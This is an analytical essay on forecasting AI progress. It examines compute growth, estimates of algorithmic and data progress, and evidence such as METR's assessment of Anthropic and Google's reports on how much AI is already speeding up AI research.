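A usable compute assumption specifies a quantity, its growth rate in each period and how capability responds. For example, a forecast might assume that the leading company's R&D compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, and that the horizon's growth rate changes in proportion. Each doubling of the horizon would then take about 50% longer from 2029.

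A slowdown in compute growth delays forecasts that assume slow AI progress more than those that assume fast progress, which widens the disagreement between them. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one working year in July 2028, before compute growth slows, so the date doesn't change. If it doubles every seven months, the slowdown moves the date from March to October 2030.

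AI chip sales would be one of the earliest signs that the assumption was failing. If the total computing power of the chips sold grew much less than 2.5-fold over a full year that included Nvidia's new generation, the leading AI companies would run out of room to grow sooner. Cuts to cloud companies' spending plans would be another sign. Chip rental prices are harder to interpret. Rising prices suggest a shortage, but falling prices could mean either that chips are plentiful or that customers have stopped paying for growth.

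The split of compute inside companies is harder to observe, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing it regularly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of the company's AI R&D compute in the first snapshot, which covered a week in July 2026. If that share rose quickly while total R&D compute did not grow, AI-driven research would be taking compute from other research, possibly including experiments it depends on.

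The assumed link between compute and capability could be wrong even if the forecast of compute growth is right. If growth in R&D compute slowed for a year or more while horizons kept doubling at the old pace, the proportional rule would be wrong, and the forecaster should remove the delay that the rule had added.

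## Checking whether data and better algorithms will keep coming

If growth in compute slows, horizons can keep doubling at the old pace only if better algorithms or better data make up the difference. Forecasters usually count both as algorithmic progress and assume that algorithmic efficiency will keep growing at a fixed rate, such as threefold a year. Researchers have estimated that rate only indirectly, by measuring how much capability has risen, working out how much of the rise extra training compute explains, and attributing the rest to algorithms.

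### How errors end up in the estimate

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes two ways to measure algorithmic progress. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability and track how much training compute models have needed to reach it. If one model needed 10^25 calculations and another, a year later, needed 2 × 10^24 for the same score, algorithmic efficiency grew fivefold. The other is to fit a formula relating capability to training compute and release date, using data from many models. The part of the improvement associated with release date counts as algorithmic progress.

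Both methods produce a remainder, so errors in the other figures end up in it. Suppose a new model does as well as last year's algorithms would have done with 15 times the compute. If the company used five times as much compute, its algorithms became three times as efficient. But companies rarely publish these figures, and if compute grew only 2.5-fold, the algorithms became six times as efficient. Training a model specifically for benchmarks also inflates the remainder, because the higher scores look like better algorithms. So does distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

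Estimates of algorithmic progress can be absurd when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold efficiency gain were repeated every month, it would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year.

### Estimates from 3 to 10 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from an earlier paper by Ho and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to 3. Later estimates are higher.

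| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Formula fitted to text prediction |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | Formula fitted to models' capability |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | Many benchmarks on one scale |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | Judgement, covering all stages of training |

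The estimate rose from 3 to 10 partly because the best guess includes reinforcement learning, which the 2024 figure leaves out. The method also affects the estimate. Two other methods in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper gave 10 and 20 instead of 6. The 2024 formula assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

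Ho still thinks that "several times a year" is about right, partly because a simple comparison implies a two- to fivefold gain each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on the MMLU exam.

Extending a horizon trend gives the same date whether algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold or tenfold a year, because the trend already includes all the growth, whatever its source. The efficiency figure matters if compute growth changes. If training compute has grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a complete halt in compute growth would slow progress to 41 percent of its old speed. If efficiency has grown tenfold, progress would slow to 59 percent. That 59 percent is the algorithmic share of progress, and it is close to the low end of a rough estimate of perhaps 60 or 80 percent in *My picture of the present in AI*. These calculations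 assume that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute.

### Gains that grow with compute

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. With a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, algorithms would have become about a million times as efficient over that period, yet Ho points out that the two models don't look that different. One explanation is that a few old improvements become more valuable as companies use more compute.

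In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. All the changes together, including replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

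Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest quality of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better quality. Extrapolating to the amount of compute in use in 2023 gives the early transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of text, adds another 3.7-fold at that level of compute. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains the researchers could account for.

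So even if researchers had discovered nothing after 2017 and had only trained bigger transformers, algorithms would have appeared to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against the 2017 transformer.

The conclusions are extrapolated from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 calculations to training runs about a million times larger. They also leave out reinforcement learning. But scale could matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They counted mixture-of-experts designs, in which each word passes through only part of the network, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues' results as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold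 a year at the frontier.

To see how this could affect a forecast, suppose compute stays at 100, in arbitrary units, while the quality of algorithms rises from 50 to 1,000. If capability is compute multiplied by quality, it rises twentyfold, from 5,000 to 100,000. If quality counts only up to the level of compute, capability only doubles, from 50 to 100, and any improvement in quality beyond 100 adds nothing until compute increases too.

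Past growth can't show which formula is more accurate. If compute and quality both triple every year, capability grows ninefold a year under the first formula and threefold under the second, but both make a straight line on a logarithmic chart. We can distinguish between the formulas only when algorithms improve and compute does not.

### What the Claude figures add

Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which took under 10^26 calculations, come fairly close to that case. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below that figure. If so, they used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, a much weaker model from 2025. This is strong evidence against the formula in which compute caps capability, at least at this scale. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

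Much of the gain came after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Conversely, METR estimates that since the start of 2026, OpenAI's models have improved at text prediction four to ten times as fast as they did between 2022 and 2025, while measures of capability show no comparable acceleration. A forecaster who inferred algorithmic progress from text prediction would have seen almost none in those Sonnet models and a very large acceleration at OpenAI.

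Kaplan's figures also suggest that some estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 calculations. If an outsider overestimates the latest model's compute threefold, its algorithms look a third as efficient as they are. If that model is the last in a two-year series, correcting the error would raise an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year to about tenfold.

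But Anthropic had more compute for experiments every year, and some of its smaller models may have learned from bigger ones. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 could have learned from the larger Mythos 5. The Claude figures therefore show that a model can improve a great deal without a bigger training run of its own, but not how quickly a company would find better algorithms if all its compute stopped growing.

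Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates how much growing compute inflates a company's own figures for efficiency gains. In his hypothetical example, a 2025 model takes 10^25 calculations and a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25. The older algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company ran the new algorithms at the old scale, and the older algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes that the correction is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with recent ones rather than with an LSTM.

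That seems a good answer for a year or two if compute stays constant. Over longer periods, researchers might use up the improvements that work at that scale, and others might not work until training runs get bigger. This dependence on scale could also raise a forecast, according to Forethought's notes, because algorithms that only work at future scales may be better than any found so far.

METR saw more internal evidence when it assessed Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell which improvements were responsible for the speedup so far or whether they can continue.

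### How much algorithmic progress is really data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what is usually called algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares two open models with nearly identical designs, Llama 2 and Qwen3. Qwen3 is far more capable, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its training data. Llama 2's data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions written for training. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence. To test this, he suggests training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

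Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment, using one model design and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Making both changes together made it about 15 times as efficient, which is a 1.57-fold gain per year over the six years.

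This supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest runs used 10^19 calculations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and the tests were easy and mostly multiple-choice. Small models gain a lot from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity for anything else. Large models have capacity to spare, and one study that Forethought cites found that with enough compute, not filtering the text at all works best. The gains from filtering may therefore shrink with scale while the gains from the transformer grow. Better designs also made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. The 2019 to 2025 results are good evidence that data matters, but the ratio of 12 to 3.7 probably doesn't hold for the leading models.

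### When the text runs out

GPT-2's training text came mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A public copy of that collection has about 9 billion tokens. Later collections draw on the whole web, but most of those in the experiment are different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. A company can move from a small part of the web to all of it only once, and it can gain only so much by selecting the same pages more carefully.

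Under Chinchilla scaling, model size and the amount of training text grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the need for text grows about 2.2-fold a year. A tenfold error in the estimated stock of usable text therefore moves the date it runs out by slightly less than three years. A forum post sharing Millidge's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, gives a range of 2028 to 2031 for when the data will run out. The post includes no calculation, and a three-year range is very narrow when nobody outside the AI companies knows which text they can use.

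The date also depends on how companies train. If most models are trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, their need for text may not grow. But companies often train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A model trained on 100 times the recommended text for its size uses ten times as much text as a model that follows the recommendation with the same training compute. Companies can also reuse the same text several times, though dozens of passes over a small, clean collection work less well than training on a larger, rougher one.

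Better algorithms can also help by letting models learn more from each word. Ho and his co-authors found in 2024 that most algorithmic progress had been of this kind, which would make a data shortage less serious. He now calls that finding weak evidence, because the uncertainty was very large and small changes to the method sometimes reversed the result.

### Whether AI can make the data it needs

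AI can already produce much of its own training data for work that a computer can check. A model attempts many problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the next model is trained on the correct solutions. That model can solve harder problems, so the process can be repeated as long as someone supplies suitable ones.

Companies now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write training questions and model answers, and they build copies of websites, terminals and file systems in which AI agents can practise. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that sell such data, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. He saw this as a reason to expect general AI later, because a model that needs purpose-built practice for every skill still lacks the general ability to learn, and covering all human work this way would be slow and very expensive. The argument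 is much stronger for a TED-AI than for an Automated Coder, which needs practice in only one kind of work.

AI-written text is less certain to help with everything else. Distillation lets developers reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but as Ho notes, copying the best model does not by itself produce a better one. The experiment with the 2019 to 2025 collections did not test AI-written text.

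People also disagree about whether AI could take over the work of improving data. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress and expects AI to find it hard, because it depends on intuition, luck and looking through examples. For instance, the researchers building the Tülu 3 models found, without any score pointing them towards it, that a small set of synthetic examples about following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. A reader replied that a Superhuman AI Researcher could by definition do such messy work, so its difficulty affects the timing more than the eventual outcome.

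Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the write-up of the 2019 to 2025 experiment, thinks automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past by training small models on different data and keeping whatever worked. Ten thousand runs of 10^19 calculations would use only a thousandth of the compute of one run of 10^26. Trials on that scale should turn up plenty of lucky finds like the one in Tülu 3, so Greenblatt's view seems more convincing where small tests are reliable, but often they aren't. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. AI could search very quickly for better data and still have to wait for the few large runs that show which finds work at large scale.

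### Ceilings on particular improvements

Some improvements have a known limit. For example, chip code that is already 50 percent efficient can at most double in efficiency. When algorithmic efficiency is growing sixfold a year, that doubling equals less than five months of progress, and a forecaster can count it only once.

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would also run into a limit. In their example, the compute costs of two necessary processes add up:

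1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If each process uses half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute use falls to 55 percent of its previous level, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the gain would only be twofold. Very rapid progress on one part of training can therefore look like the start of an intelligence explosion but contribute little to the next model.

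Many past gains could happen only once, such as using the whole web, correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text, or giving reinforcement learning a large share of the compute. But when one source of gains runs out, the others can continue. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and better selection of web text contributes a factor of 1.5, efficiency would still grow fourfold a year without it. Adding up the limits of the known sources would also underestimate the total possible gain, because it leaves out improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

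### Breakthroughs that no trend line dates

Much of the seemingly smooth progress in algorithms came from a single invention, the transformer. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 72 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. It arrived in 2017, and its benefits spread over several years because companies kept adding compute. Nobody could have predicted its arrival date by extending the trend in LSTM performance.

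Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, changed the trend again in 2024. Ho estimates that the early ones were equivalent to about a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI dates the 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from then would have been behind by April 2026 by 1.8 years of progress at the earlier rate.

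A trend fitted over a decade already includes the effect of past breakthroughs, so adding an allowance for new ones would count breakthroughs twice. But extending a trend that starts in 2024 for many years assumes that new breakthroughs will take over if the gains from reinforcement learning slow, because that one breakthrough accounts for most of the trend.

The transformer and reasoning models came seven years apart, which gives a very rough estimate of how often breakthroughs of that size occur. If they came at random, once every seven years on average, the chance of at least one in any two-year period would be about 25 percent. With only two cases, the true frequency could easily be twice or half as high, and AI systems that test far more ideas than people could raise it. A forecast for the next two years can reasonably be based on methods already in use, but a forecast that reaches into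 the 2030s depends heavily on inventions that nobody has made yet, so it needs a much wider range of dates, both earlier and later.

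## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies report that AI already helps people find new methods, which should make those methods arrive sooner. Their figures range from no significant acceleration at Google DeepMind to an average twelvefold speed-up among Anthropic's staff. Much of this spread arises because "speed-up" refers to several different quantities.

### Code, tasks, researchers and progress

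Someone who says that AI has sped up research may mean that AI writes a lot of the code, that people finish certain tasks sooner, that researchers get more done overall, or that AI capabilities are improving faster. The figure for one of these can be large while the figure for another is tiny.

Suppose coding takes up 30 percent of a researcher's week and AI makes it four times as fast. The same work now takes 77.5 percent of a week, so the researcher works 1.29 times as fast. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the product of the square roots of labour and experimental compute, and compute stays the same, algorithms improve 1.14 times as fast. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress and larger training runs supply the rest, overall progress speeds up by 7 percent. AI might therefore write nearly all of a company's code while the trend in its models' capabilities barely changes.

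Doing the calculation in the other direction turns a moderate gain in the pace of progress into an enormous uplift for researchers.

### How much code AI writes

AI's contribution to research is easiest to count in code. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its software, but noted that the company's figures are unaudited. This kind of measure soon stops being informative, because a share can't rise above 100 percent however much faster the work gets.

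The amount of code per person has no such ceiling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of the code. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold figure still implies a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In the simplest model of this kind, a researcher's output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. Eight times the code then doubles output if coding is a third of the job, and multiplies it by 2.8 if coding is half. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025. If AI uses two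 lines where a person would have used one, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the uplift falls to 1.6 if coding is a third of the job.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. The result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These figures measure the program's speed, not the uplift in researchers' work, and the training code in the test may be far easier to improve than the code Anthropic already uses.

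### Timing people with and without AI

The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to allow AI on randomly chosen tasks, forbid it on the rest, and compare the times. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

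Those AI tools are long out of date, so the measured slowdown no longer applies. The later speedup estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 times from METR (2026) is probably too low, because some developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so these trials are becoming harder to run as their results become more important.

The finding that developers overestimated their own speed has held up better. They thought they had saved 20 percent of their time, which would be an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor when they reported an uplift of 4, the true figure would be about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for other people and better tools, but a forecaster who uses a self-report without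 correcting it assumes that the factor is 1.

METR has also tried to estimate the speedup from records of AI use. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to put an upper bound on the speedup. Transcripts can probably give only an upper bound, because people hand AI the tasks it is good at, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

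### Why self-reports mislead

METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take has worked ten times as fast, but the last nine may not have been worth much, so value is the better guide for forecasting AI progress.

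The answers were fairly consistent, and METR found serious anomalies in only 3 percent of them, but the respondents could all be overestimating in the same way. They thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The trial involved different people and kinds of work, so it doesn't directly contradict the respondents' estimates, but it is a reason to doubt them.

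The change over time may be more reliable than the level. Respondents put the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. If they overestimated both by the same factor, the growth between them is still right. The part above 1 grew from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months, a little slower than the five months in Kokotajlo's hand calculation. But they forecast only 2.5 times for March 2027, which would mean a doubling time of about 20 months. Either they expected the gains to slow sharply or, like many forecasters, they found it hard to imagine that the recent pace would continue.

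Anthropic's April figure of 4 was an average over staff who were using Claude Mythos Preview. According to a comment on a post by wunan, an earlier set of answers from the company's heaviest users had a median of 2 and a mean above 3. This means a few very high answers pulled the mean up. If the April answers were similarly skewed, most of the staff reported less than 4.

It is also unclear what the staff meant by a 4x gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition: AI gives an uplift of 4 if Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance and instead have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that this was true of Anthropic in April. An engineer answering a survey could easily have been thinking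 only of coding.

Small samples and coarse questions also cause errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small size, its framing and the few answers it allowed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A poor survey can mislead in either direction, and this one supported a reassuring conclusion.

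### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best evidence about the pace of AI progress as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the report that METR published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models.

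Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Forecasts that use this result should therefore use the wider range.

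The estimate also depends on which models METR includes, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate, as it did for an earlier one, which rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models, which METR dated by when most employees could use them, make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

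A slow period before October 2025 would make the later pace look faster than it is. So would tuning models to internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested such tuning as one possible explanation for the jump to Mythos Preview. METR notes that the strongest models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

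METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff saw "signs of life".

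METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share allows for added R&D compute, but this is compatible with METR's view because most R&D compute goes to experiments. Tadepalli's estimate has the advantage that anyone can check it, while METR had the advantage of seeing the internal data.

The 80 percent applies only to the increase. Suppose the pace of progress was 1 and is now 2. AI then supplies 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress is twice as fast as it used to be, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be today without AI. If AI supplies only half of the increase, the speedup from AI falls to about 1.3 times.

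### What outsiders cannot check

Most of METR's best evidence is missing from the report because Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public. METR lists important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. That is plausible, since a list of which training methods worked would be very useful to a competitor.

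Readers can examine the argument from the internal index, but they can't check the 80 percent figure or METR's view that no bottleneck was about to stop the acceleration. METR writes that much of the full evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, but a forecaster who relies on it is trusting the judgement of a few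 people, who did not all agree.

### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

An Anthropic policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. The company must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as they did at their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speed-up, rather than more compute or other inputs.

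In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research much faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Brinsa writes that the private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

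By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so more precise measurement with any one method would not settle the question. The baseline is uncertain too. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may have been slower than the fastest sustained pace before that period. If so, the figure that counts for the threshold is below METR's 1.9. But AI may already have been helping a little in those years, which would raise the figure.

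### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra begins with effective compute. If training runs are growing no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose training runs and algorithms each used to supply half. If the total doubles from 1 to 2 and training runs still supply 0.5, algorithms must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it. This step assumes that twice the progress on the index means twice the growth in effective compute.

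Next she asks how much more labour it would take to make algorithms improve that much faster. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine by the square-root rule, and that experimental compute hasn't grown faster than before. Doubling the pace through labour alone then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, so her range is 4 to 9.

In the last step, Cotra accounts for discoveries getting harder. A company that has been moving fast for several months has used up the easy improvements sooner, while its human staff has grown only at the usual rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more uplift just to keep the pace doubled. For this reason, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, but she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

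She means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast. A company would gain less from having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

Repeating the first two steps from different starting points shows how much the answer depends on the starting point. The figures below assume that better algorithms used to account for half of progress, and that causes other than AI also contributed by improving algorithms.

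| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Faster algorithmic progress due to AI | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 80% | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| 2× | 50% | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 2× | 80% | 2.1× | 4.6× |
| 2× | 100% | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 80% | 2.8× | 7.7× |

METR's central figures imply an uplift of about 4.6, before any allowance for discoveries getting harder. If Anthropic also has twice as much experimental compute as the old trend would have given it, and that isn't already part of the 20 percent METR attributes to other causes, the uplift halves to 2.3. But if labour can't make up for scarce experiments as easily as the square-root rule allows, the uplift must be higher than Cotra's estimate, and beyond some level of difficulty no amount of labour could make up for them.

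Cotra supports her estimate of 10 with informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who in October put their uplift from the best internal model at about 12. People voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The agreement between the two figures is encouraging but may be a coincidence. Her general point, that researchers must have sped up more than progress has, seems right unless more compute or hiring caused most of the acceleration. Her estimate of 10 is much less certain, and anything from 2 to 10 is easy to defend.

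### Google DeepMind's steady trend

A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Google. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

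In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is the broad sense of the phrase.

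Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be right. If discoveries are getting harder, AI could be a major factor without speeding up progress, because its growing share of the work would only keep progress from slowing. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models between the first one in mid-October and 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer gains. Frequent releases alone are poor evidence of faster progress, though, because a company can split the same year's progress into two models or eight.

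AI writes a similar share of the code at both companies, more than 75 percent of Google's production code and more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges. At Google, AI did most of the work in about 44 percent of code changes in April and 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed people to guide or contribute repeatedly. If these companies really differ so much in the pace of their progress, the share of code written by AI is nearly useless for predicting that pace.

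More likely, much of the difference comes from how the companies measure progress. Google and Anthropic use indexes built from different benchmarks, and Google's word "significant" allows for a small acceleration. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company whose progress had sped up by 20 or 30 percent could honestly report a steady trend. Some of the difference may still be real, because Anthropic has been increasing its compute spending about fourfold a year and may have given its researchers stronger internal models sooner. An outside team with METR's level of access could test this by placing both companies' internal models on one index and dating each model by when most staff could first use it.

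### Checking an uplift figure

Before using an uplift figure, a forecaster should find out what it multiplies. A figure for lines of code has to be adjusted, at least for code that is longer or less useful. A figure for speed on certain tasks has to be combined with the share of the working week those tasks took before AI. For a self-reported figure, the forecaster should check the exact question, how many people answered, and whether the published number is a median or a mean.

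A figure for how much faster research is than in 2025 includes the effect of everything that has changed since then, including new staff and compute. A figure for how much faster it is than it would be without AI is supposed to leave those out. A forecasting model that already has separate terms for staff and compute should use the second figure, or it will count their contribution twice.

It also helps to convert the figure into a pace of progress and compare that pace with a chart of capabilities. Under Cotra's first two assumptions, with algorithms supplying half of progress, a researcher uplift of 2 makes overall progress 1.2 times as fast, an uplift of 4 makes it 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 makes it 2.2 times as fast. If a company reported an uplift of 12 while its models kept improving at the old pace, it would have to explain where the extra work was going.

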